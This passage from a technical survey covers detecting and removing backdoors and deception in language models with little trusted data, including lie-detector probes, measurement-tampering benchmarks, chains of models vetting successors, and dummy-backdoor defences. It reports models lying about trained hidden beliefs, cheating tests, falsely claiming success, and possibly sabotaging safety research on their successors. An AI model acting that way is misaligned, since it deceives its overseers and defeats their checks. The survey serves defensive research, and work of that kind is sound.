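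The team might use such an algorithm to estimate the average activations on normal prompts, which it needs to compute Mahalanobis distance. The algorithm gives each data point its own estimate of the average, but makes all the estimates fit within a small ellipse. Bad points can influence the estimates for good points only by changing the shape of the ellipse. If they change it much, they stand out as outliers and the algorithm removes them. The algorithm then groups the estimates into clusters and returns one candidate average per cluster. Bad points close to the clean data remain, but they can't move the average far.

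Let σ be the largest standard deviation of the clean points in any direction. For any ε up to 0.5, the algorithm guarantees that

number of candidates ≤ 1 / [(1 − ε) × α]

distance from the best candidate to the true average ≤ *C* × σ × √[log(2/α) / (αε)]

where *C* is a constant that Charikar and colleagues leave unspecified. If 10% of the data is good, setting ε to 0.5 gives at most 20 candidates, the best of which is within 7.7*C*σ of the true average. Setting ε to 0.05 shortens the list to 10 but raises the distance to 24.5*C*σ.

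The next step is to use the verified prompts to choose a candidate from the list. If *C* is 1 and a wrong candidate lies 40σ from the best one, a verified prompt has less than a 1% chance of being closer to the wrong candidate than to the best one. The number of verified prompts needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of 100 needs about twice as many as a list of 10.

The team could also ignore the 100,000 prompts and average the verified ones. With 4,096 activations that each vary by σ, the average of 30 prompts would typically be about 12σ from the truth, and the average of five about 29σ. So even if *C* is only 1, the untrusted data helps a lot with five verified prompts but only modestly with 30. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) identifies the same weakness in earlier algorithms. The team can only use verified points to pick the best candidate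 on the list, so if every candidate is inaccurate, the final answer will be too.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as the clean share falls. At 0.1%, the list could have 2,000 entries, and even if *C* is 1, the best entry might be 123σ from the truth, while a single verified prompt would typically be only 64σ away.

For some tasks the guarantee is nearly useless even at 10%. For training a linear classifier, Charikar and colleagues' limit on the extra loss is about 3.2 (again ignoring constants), but a classifier that always gives both answers equal probability has a loss of only 0.69. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) obtains a guarantee for a simple kind of classifier when most of the people labelling the data are adversaries, but it has to assume that the honest labellers are right more often than not on every item.

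The verified points must come from the same distribution as the rest of the clean data, and this is the condition the team is most likely to violate. The expert can probably vouch for 30 short factual answers much more easily than for 30 long programs. If the team relies on those answers, it might select the candidate that best describes short factual questions, even if that candidate comes from an attacker's data and another describes normal behaviour better overall.

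### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers hope that a detector trained on questions people can check will also work on questions they can't. The detector might instead learn to output what people would believe, like the human simulator described earlier.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets to test this. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements of whether something good happened. The measurements always match the truth in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted examples they are sometimes all "yes" when the truth is "no", and the detector's builder doesn't know when.

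One dataset turns the diamond in the vault into short computer programs. A program might remove the diamond, leave a rock that is just as hard, and rewrite the functions that report the vault's shine and contents. All three measurements then indicate a diamond that is no longer there. The detector has to give real successes higher scores than fake ones:

| What the model judges | Which examples are trusted | How well detection worked |
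|---|---|---|
| Whether the diamond is still in the vault | Programs built only from actions that can't fool all the measurements | Four techniques clearly beat simple baselines |
| Whether an AI in a story will meet its profit target | Simply written stories from a narrower set of prompts | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Whether a text meets a condition | Texts without the edits designed to mislead the measurements | The best technique beat the baselines but fell well short of a model trained on the true answers |
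| Whether a program is correct | Functions of at most four lines, leaving out wrong ones that pass some tests | No technique came much closer than the baselines to a model trained on the true answers |

Probes trained on the simple, trusted stories did worse than guessing on the complicated, untrusted ones. Their AUROC was well below 0.5, which means they tended to rank fake successes above real ones.

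The technique that did best on the stories uses failed attempts at tampering. If the vault's hardness and shine look right but its contents don't, someone may have tried to fool all three measurements and missed one. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to tell these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then used it to look for signs of tampering in cases where every measurement was positive. This requires no true labels for the untrusted examples, but some attempts must fail visibly. The text and program-correctness datasets lack strong evidence of this kind. The team could try the same approach by running several different checks on each answer and studying the answers where the checks disagree.

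In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested easy-to-hard generalisation with 96 models that answered correctly for Alice and made systematic errors for Bob. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe could succeed in training by learning to predict either the correct answer or the model's answer, and only testing on Bob's questions could show which it had learned.

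On those questions, a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers had an average AUROC of 0.53 when scored against the truth. Probes trained with true labels reached 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions reached 0.79, closing about three quarters of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87. It closed 92% of the gap for questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% for science questions.

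Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes copied the model's output. Both kinds could do well on Alice's easy questions, so Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well on those questions as the best probe from any layer. They based this rule partly on results from Bob's questions, so the team would be assuming that its own model has the same pattern across layers.

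Adding unverified questions made some probes worse. One method that looks for consistent answers without labels recovered 54% of the gap when trained only on Alice's easy questions, but 15% when trained on all the questions. A larger set can therefore be less useful than a small one that people understand.

### Results on stronger models

Both benchmarks used models that are small and old by current standards. The evidence since then is mixed, partly because researchers mean different things by "hard". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama 3.1 8B. But in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes for different tasks relied on almost entirely different features and often failed to transfer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) helps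 explain the difference. Its probes transferred well between simple factual tasks but poorly from simple to harder factual tasks, whatever instructions the prompt contained. Probes may work much better on statements that rearrange facts the model has already learned than on questions that require further steps, such as counting.

Early results from finetuning a whole model on easy questions were also more promising than later ones. In work from 2024, models finetuned on easy data often did about as well on hard problems as models finetuned on hard data. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), which measures how difficult each question is for models, found only limited generalisation, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy.

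In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained an easy-to-hard probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then tested it on harder tasks, alongside methods that use no labels, to try to recreate the conditions in which these methods would matter.

In one test, the methods were used to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. When the researchers added a note that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but almost every method sorted them mainly by political leaning. The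 methods picked up whatever was most prominent to the model, which was sometimes an opinion rather than the truth.

The easy-to-hard probe did better at spotting malicious computer commands. Although it was trained only on comparisons of numbers, it reached an AUROC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.67 with Llama 3.1 8B. No other method exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of its training examples were safe commands. The team's own collection will probably be just as one-sided, so a small set of easy questions with both true and false answers may help more than thousands of ordinary prompts. But two models are weak evidence that the approach improves with model size.

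Most of the methods also gave overconfident scores. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false, and the scores for the opinions varied about as much as those for the solutions. They therefore couldn't use a confident score as a sign that the model knew the answer.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separates truth from what a user expects to hear. In one test, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but they did poorly on this test and on lies told to please the user. A team that checked its probe only on those five kinds would have missed these failures.

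Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) ran the broadest test on recent models in *Did you lie?*. They trained the "Did you lie?" probe, mentioned earlier, on a very easy question about which country a famous city is in. They compared it with two other detectors that use a model's activations or output probabilities, and with a second model that reads the suspect's written reasoning. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models when a prompt had told the model to lie.

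They then trained 13 models to hide something. One, for example, believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. To check that it really held this belief, they asked it to translate a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The better of the two base models produced models that acted on the trained belief in 78% of such tests. The detectors did much worse on these models than on prompted lies (the figures are the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is guessing):

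| Detector | Lies told because of a prompt | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true statements with honest or deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probabilities of answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The model that read the suspect's reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the test was biased in its favour because Cooney and colleagues had discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. When they created the belief about gender with a prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85, so the probe's decline probably comes from the finetuning rather than the subject of the lie. This matters because the team's model would have learned any hidden behaviour in training.

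Cooney and colleagues conclude that such detectors might contribute to a wider audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They are also too weak to extend a reference set on their own. If 5% of the answers in a collection are lies, and a detector catches 65% of the lies and passes 65% of the honest answers, about 2.8% of the answers it passes will still be lies.

### What happens over repeated rounds

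The team could extend the set in stages by building a filter from the expert's 30 prompts, using it to admit a larger batch, and then rebuilding the filter from that batch. Each filter would be trained on more varied data than the last, but that data would also reflect the previous filter's mistakes.

Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 prompts are poisoned. The first filter passes 99% of the clean prompts and 10% of the poisoned ones, so it admits 94,050 clean prompts and 500 poisoned ones. The contamination rate is

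500 / 94,550 ≈ 0.5%

The team rebuilds its filter from this batch and applies it to a second collection like the first. If the poisoned prompts weaken the filter until it passes 40% of the poison, it admits 2,000 poisoned prompts along with the 94,050 clean ones, and the contamination rate is

2,000 / 96,050 ≈ 2.1%

If the filter stopped catching poison, contamination would reach about 5%, the same as in the collection itself. It could rise higher if the filter began selecting poisoned prompts at a higher rate than clean ones, as some of the outlier detectors in Zeng and colleagues' tests did.

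How much a contamination rate of 0.5% would weaken a filter depends on the filter. In the tests described earlier, 1% contamination ruined one detector of poisoned images but barely affected Keenan and colleagues' method. However, the 500 prompts are the poisoned ones that were hardest for the first filter to recognise, rather than a random sample, so the second filter learns to treat exactly those as normal. It may still catch obvious poison, in which case a test with obvious planted examples would not reveal the problem.

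The simplest way to stop the drift is to build every filter from the 30 verified prompts alone. Each filter would then pass 10% of the poison, and each batch would stay about 0.5% poisoned. But the filters would learn nothing about the kinds of prompt the expert left out.

If the team does want to learn from each batch, people should check a fresh random sample of the batch before it is used to build the next filter. With 300 prompts and perfect checkers, the team has about an 80% chance of finding at least one poisoned prompt in the first batch and a 99.8% chance in the second, so it would almost certainly notice the drift by then. If the checkers recognise only 14% of poisoned prompts, which was the detection rate for correctly labelled poisoned images in Zeng and colleagues' study, the chances fall to about 20% and 58%. Prompts that pass a thorough check can also join the verified set,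 so that set can grow without relying on the filter.

A second filter helps if it comes from a separate source, such as a different group of experts and an unrelated model. If each filter passes 10% of the poisoned prompts and their mistakes are independent, only 50 of the 5,000 get through both, and contamination falls to about 0.05%. If both filters miss the same 500, contamination stays at about 0.5%. Two filters built from the same admitted batch are likely to share many of their mistakes.

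### Models that help to vet their successors

AI developers face a similar problem when they use one model to help check the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which researchers first establish that an initial model, Agent 0, isn't scheming, which the paper defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 0 then helps produce the evidence that Agent 1 isn't scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. Agent 0 has the same role as the expert's 30 prompts. If Agent 0 is scheming, it could sabotage the research on its successors.

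Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, expect people to make most of the important judgements in the early stages. Models would write code, run experiments, create test scenarios and monitor other models, while people set the goals and assembled the safety assessment. Some of that assessment might be informal, and they cite the survey of staff who use the model in Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. Even routine work requires judgement, since a model that runs automated tests must choose which behaviours to look for and how to present its findings. In later stages, models would propose the research and write the assessments, and people would review the results much as a funding body reviews a grant.

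Some researchers argue that extending a trusted set through a chain of models could go badly wrong even if no model in the chain is scheming. Models trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes that people notice, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss. A model can also make errors that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test" and so revealing to the model under examination that it is being tested. Current models also misreport their work in cruder ways. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases.

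Researchers can also become overconfident if they treat tests as independent when the tests share an assumption. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next model is scheming, and it passes ten tests. A harmless model would pass them all, and a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.01%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming model would pass every one. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 2.2%, or about 200 times as high. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared mistakes to be more common when copies of one model do the research, because the copies have the same weights and training data.

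Some developers are more hopeful about training models to make these judgements well. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the idea that training on a growing range of tasks, mostly ones with checkable answers, will also improve performance on other tasks. They argue that models' skill at writing may not be evidence for this, because people can judge good writing fairly reliably and developers can therefore train for it directly. Nobody can reliably judge whether a body of research shows that a more capable model is safe, and a wrong answer might be discovered only after the model had caused serious harm.

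Researchers could test the process by giving a model the notes from a finished project that is too recent to be in its training data, then comparing its conclusions with the known results. They could also have one model hide errors in a set of papers and see whether AI-assisted reviewers find them. To make human review manageable, a model could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, scored by how well another model can predict the original findings from them. Choosing a few existing papers would be simpler, but people would then have to trust the model's choice.

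The remedies for a drifting filter apply here too. People could examine each new model afresh instead of relying on its predecessor's approval, and a model from an unrelated developer could repeat the most important tests. These remedies are needed more here than in the team's case. A useless filter would leave the team's contamination at about the original collection's 5%, but the risk in a chain of models can keep rising with each generation. If each new model had a 2% chance of being a schemer that the checks missed, the chance of at least one in ten generations would be about 18%, and that schemer could then help approve every later model.

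## What can be done when no clean reference exists

Every method for extending a reference set starts from a few examples that someone can vouch for. The team may lack even those, or may fear that a fault affects every answer its model gives. The team would then have to recognise triggers, correct the model's answers or remove a backdoor without knowing what normal looks like. If that fails, it can train a new model.

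### What theory rules out

In 2022, cryptographers proved that, under standard assumptions in their field, attackers can plant some backdoors that no efficient inspection of a model can find. The team therefore can't count on any test to certify its model as clean. It might still recognise the trigger when a user sends it, which would be enough to block the answer. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game:

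1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses what kind of inputs users will send and picks a harmless function *f* from some class of functions that answer yes or no.
2. One of those inputs becomes the trigger, by chance.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or *f*\* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

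The defender gets a complete description of the function, much as the team has its model's weights. The defender can also draw ordinary inputs, which the backdoor almost never affects, but sees only the suspect function's answers to them. The defender therefore has no clean labels and no clean model. A class of functions is defendable if some method wins this game with high probability against every attacker.

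The trigger has to be random because the defender could not otherwise win, even for very simple functions. Suppose each function in the class accepts a single password and rejects everything else. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an *f* that accepts only the trigger and an *f*\* that accepts only some other random password. Whichever function the defender received, it would accept one random password and reject the input at hand.

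If computing time is unlimited, the defender's chances depend on the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. The best achievable chance of winning is

1 − (a constant × VC dimension × ε)

or 50% if that is higher, since the defender can always guess.

The winning method trains many replacements for the suspect function on that function's answers and has them vote on the input in question. Each replacement learns from only about 1/(5ε) random inputs, so there is at least an 80% chance that the attacker altered none of them and the replacement has seen only the harmless function's answers. The defender raises an alarm if most replacements disagree with the suspect function on the input in question.

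With a VC dimension of 100 and an ε of one in a million, each replacement can learn from 200,000 inputs, and the defender loses at most about 0.15% of the time. If ε is one in a thousand, each replacement can learn from only 200 inputs, which is too few for the guarantee to hold. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights. If the team's model had a VC dimension of 8 billion, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in 8 billion.

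The general version of this method also takes exponential time. For a defender with realistic computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples is also efficiently defendable, by the same kind of vote. But they prove that the class of all circuits of moderate size is not, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that a program can scramble circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits that behave identically. Under these assumptions, an attacker can keep every efficient defender's accuracy barely above chance. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so the team shouldn't expect an efficient method that works for every network.

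Both assumptions are unproved, but Christiano and colleagues note that cryptographers showed in 2021 how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard for computers to solve.

### Looking at how the answer came about

Some functions are much easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives the answer at the end of the path. Christiano and colleagues show that if all inputs are equally likely, the defender can detect a trigger in a small tree by counting the tests on the trigger's path.

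Suppose the harmless tree has 1,000 endpoints and the attacker may change the output on at most one input in a trillion. If two trees disagree on the trigger, they disagree on every input that follows the trigger's path in both trees. To stay within the attacker's limit, the two paths must contain at least 40 questions in total, so at least one has 20 or more. In the harmless tree, a path that long receives at most about one input in a million, so all such paths together receive at most about 0.1% of inputs. A long path is therefore strong evidence of a trigger, and the defender can notice it without any other inputs or labels.

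This defence examines how the function computed its answer, as mechanistic anomaly detection tries to do for neural networks. Its obvious generalisation, checking each part of a function for unusual behaviour, can fail. Christiano and colleagues describe a backdoored logical formula in which every component receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. The inputs each component receives on the trigger are therefore common, and a detector that checked the components one by one would find nothing unusual.

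They are interested in backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptively aligned models, and they point out where the analogy fails. Nobody picks a deceptive model's trigger at random, and a defence that relies on learning may repeat the process that produced the deception. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how a model reaches its answers, and about giving the defender more information on how the model was made. Access to the whole training process might make even an obfuscated backdoor detectable, but the team has only the finished weights.

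### Cleaning answers without finding the backdoor

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove a backdoor's effect without establishing whether the model has one. It compares them to handwashing, which people do without first checking for germs and which does no harm if there are none.

One approach starts from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers gets 15% of questions wrong, scattered at random. To find 27 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 12, asks the program for 27 + 12 and 45 − 12, and then asks it to add the results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with different random numbers, the majority answer will be wrong about 1% of the time. The user never learns whether the program would have given the wrong answer to 27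 + 45.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to models that predict a number, if the true relationship is close to a straight line. Suppose a model values flats by size, and the user suspects tampering with its answer for 100 square metres. If it values 50 square metres at €200,000 and 70 at €280,000, a line through those points gives €400,000 for 100. The method repeats this with many random pairs of points and takes the median of the estimates. When the model uses several features, the method chooses pairs that lie on a line with the suspect input, so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. An attacker can't have corrupted the model's answers to many such inputs without making it visibly inaccurate.

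This requires no correctly labelled examples, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of inputs, *n*. But extending a line far beyond its two points magnifies errors. Guaranteeing a given accuracy requires the suspect model's ordinary answers to be about 20*n* times as accurate. A refined version reduces this loss of accuracy by using correctly labelled examples to measure any steady bias the attacker has introduced.

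For another family of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, Goldwasser and colleagues can build an entire clean model. They query the suspect model many times to find which patterns in the input matter, then estimate each pattern's importance from correctly labelled examples. The attacker has no influence on the result, because the suspect model is used only to find the patterns, and any sufficiently accurate model would lead to the same ones.

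Even the version that uses no labelled examples has requirements that amount to a reference. The suspect model must be accurate on average, and to check this the defender needs correctly labelled examples, on the order of 400 for a permitted error rate of 5%. The defender must also know the form of the true relationship and what ordinary inputs look like, and the attacker must have no control over either.

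Nobody knows of a comparable rule for language. The team can't compute the right answer to a question about encryption from the model's answers to two random questions. The team could instead ask the same question in several slightly different ways and take the majority answer, but this does not provide the same protection. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers to a whole group of similar inputs without noticeably lowering its average accuracy.

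### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

In several recent defences for language models, the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If the unknown backdoor relies on some of the same internal mechanisms as the planted one, this training may remove it too.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) tested whether removal spreads in this way. The study used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue normally after that backdoor's trigger.

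In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor hardly affected it. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly and usually survived when other kinds were removed. Training on the same sort of text without any triggers left all the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the suppression. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor suppressed another most when the two removals changed the model's activations in similar ways.

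Each removal used about 84 million tokens of web text. The defender has to trust that text, although it is much easier to find than a verified set of answers.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, turned the idea into a defence for someone who has received a finished model. The unknown backdoors in their main tests made a model comply with harmful requests. The defenders finetuned the model to comply when a request contained a made-up word, then finetuned it again to refuse those same requests. They measured how often Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 99 harmful requests that contained the attacker's trigger:

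| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Finetuning on refusals only | Dummy backdoor planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| A particular sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

Refusals alone did much less, as the last two columns show, which suggests that planting the dummy backdoor matters. Results were similar on two other models, although one, Mistral 7B, became somewhat less helpful.

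To use the method, the defender does not need to know the trigger but must know what the attacker wants the model to do. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors that cause different behaviours, but this would take more computing power and might make the model less useful. They did not test the method against attackers who had prepared for it.

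The defender also has to supply the correct responses. This is easy for harmful requests, because a refusal will do. But if the attacker wanted the model to recommend an encryption library with a security hole, the defender would first have to think of that possibility and then find out which library is safe, which amounts to building a small reference set on encryption.

### Merging triggers during training

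*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a defense that doesn't require guessing the attacker's aim. The defender starts with instruction data that may contain poison, first replaces 4% of it with examples of four new triggers, each of which leads to a string of unrelated words, and then finetunes a model on the result. Kim and Lee hope the model will learn a single general response to triggers, including the attacker's. The defender then finetunes the model again on 128 clean examples, with and without the new triggers, and rewards it for preferring the normal answer to the nonsense.

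Kim and Lee tested this on four backdoors that made Llama 2 7B answer rudely, each with a different kind of trigger. The attacks' success rates fell from 84–96% to below 1%. Finetuning on the 128 clean examples alone left the success rates of three of the four attacks above 80%. The method worked about as well on Qwen3 8B, but that model then handled only 77–81% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 90% for a model trained without poisoned data.

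The 128 examples are the clean reference, and Kim and Lee chose that number because people can check that many by hand. The defender must also control the finetuning, which is a larger obstacle for the team. The team could use the method if it started from a base model and a public instruction dataset, but not on the finished model it downloaded. The attackers in these tests also poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than a backdoor needs, and a backdoor planted with fewer poisoned examples might not merge with the defender's triggers as readily.

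*Backdoor Collapse* describes a similar procedure for models that already have a backdoor. The procedure reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41% without knowledge of the triggers. But its second step finetunes the model to restore harmless outputs, so the defender again needs examples of good answers.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on how often such methods fail, based on 115 experiments on finetuned agents. Planting a new backdoor with a harmless response erased about 56% of the original ones, and removing the new one erased almost all the rest. Backdoors were harder to remove when up to four were planted together in a model. Removing one that the defender knew about left 8 of 60 others in place.

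All these success rates come from researchers who knew the attacker's trigger and could test it afterwards. The team, which would not know the attacker's trigger, could confirm only that its own planted backdoor was gone. To learn a little more, it could plant two backdoors of different kinds, remove one, and check whether the second still works. If the second survives, the team should assume that an unknown backdoor might too. If the second disappears, that is encouraging only to the extent that the attacker's backdoor resembles the team's. None of these experiments involved a deceptively aligned model, which might have no link between a trigger and a response for the training to break.

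### Editing the weights

Some defences use planted backdoors to find the weights responsible for an unknown backdoor, then change those weights directly. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, make several pairs of copies of the suspect model. They finetune one copy in each pair on clean data plus a new backdoor, and the other on clean data only, then subtract one copy's weights from the other's. The unknown backdoor is in both copies, so it largely cancels out, leaving the changes that the new backdoor caused. Changes that recur across many planted backdoors show which parts of the model tend to link triggers to responses. The defender removes or resets those parts, then briefly finetunes the suspect model to restore its fluency.

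The edit has to be broad because backdoors are spread through the model. In Llama 2 7B, a backdoor still worked after Li and Kim undid its changes to the MLP layers (the parts that mainly store associations) in up to eleven consecutive blocks. Their method doesn't need a clean model, which is what "clean reference" means in their title, but it does need clean data to finetune half of the copies and to repair the edited model.

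In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) build a reusable collection of typical backdoor patterns. They train many pairs of models from the same base model, one with a backdoor and one without, and combine the differences in their weights into these patterns. For a suspect model, their method, ProtoPurify, finds the pattern that best matches how finetuning changed the model's weights, then weakens the matching changes in the later layers. Attack success fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, while accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than 3%.

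ProtoPurify needs the suspect model's base model and a set of clean models finetuned from that base, but it doesn't need clean data for the suspect model's own task or any further training of the suspect model. Like other methods that compare a model with its base, it would miss a backdoor introduced during pretraining.

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier defence from much the same group, assumes more. In its setting, a user gives an outside company a pretrained model and training data, and gets back a finetuned model that may have a backdoor. The user trains a clean model on less than a tenth of the original data and merges its weights with the suspect model's, which dilutes the backdoor. *Lethe* also adds harmless background information to each prompt. It reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 98%, but it needs some of the original training data, which the team never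 had.

The team doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor, so it should also consider how much a defence might reduce the accuracy of a harmless model, especially if the team has little clean data. Xu and colleagues found that, in image classifiers, this loss depends heavily on how much clean data the defender has. A method that removes rarely used parts of the network and then finetunes the rest lowered a backdoor-free model's accuracy by 3.79 percentage points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, but by only 0.28 points with all of it.

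### Training a new model

Anyone with enough correct data can discard the suspect model and train another. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore consider removing the compromise worthwhile only if it takes far fewer resources than training a new model. They also show that removal can't always meet this standard. If the right answers follow no pattern, a suspect model's answer to one question gives no information about any other, and asking it questions is no better than collecting the same number of labelled examples.

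The cost of training a new model from scratch depends mostly on the model's size. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If a processor performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would take about 83 processor-hours and cost under $200. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 500,000 processor-hours and cost $1 million, not counting staff, failed runs or work on the data.

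If a team only wants to sort customers' emails into ten categories, training a small model on documented data may be cheaper than investigating a large suspect one. For a general assistant, retraining makes sense mainly if a hidden fault could do very serious harm, or if many organisations share the cost.

A cheaper option is to keep the base model and repeat only the finetuning, with examples the team has collected and checked. This removes anything an attacker added during the original finetuning, but leaves any backdoor from pretraining in place. It is a good choice if the team has reason to trust the base model's developer but not whoever finetuned it.

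If the team retrains the model, it has to trust the training data, the software and the people who can change them. Reusing the web text that poisoned the old model may reproduce the backdoor. But data and software are easier to check than billions of trained weights, and the team can keep records and save checkpoints from the first day.

None of this prevents faults that arise without an attacker. If ordinary training made the old model deceptively aligned, similar training on clean data could do the same to the new one. The team would at least have records of the training process, which Christiano and colleagues hope could make such a fault detectable, but nobody yet has a reliable way to use them for this.
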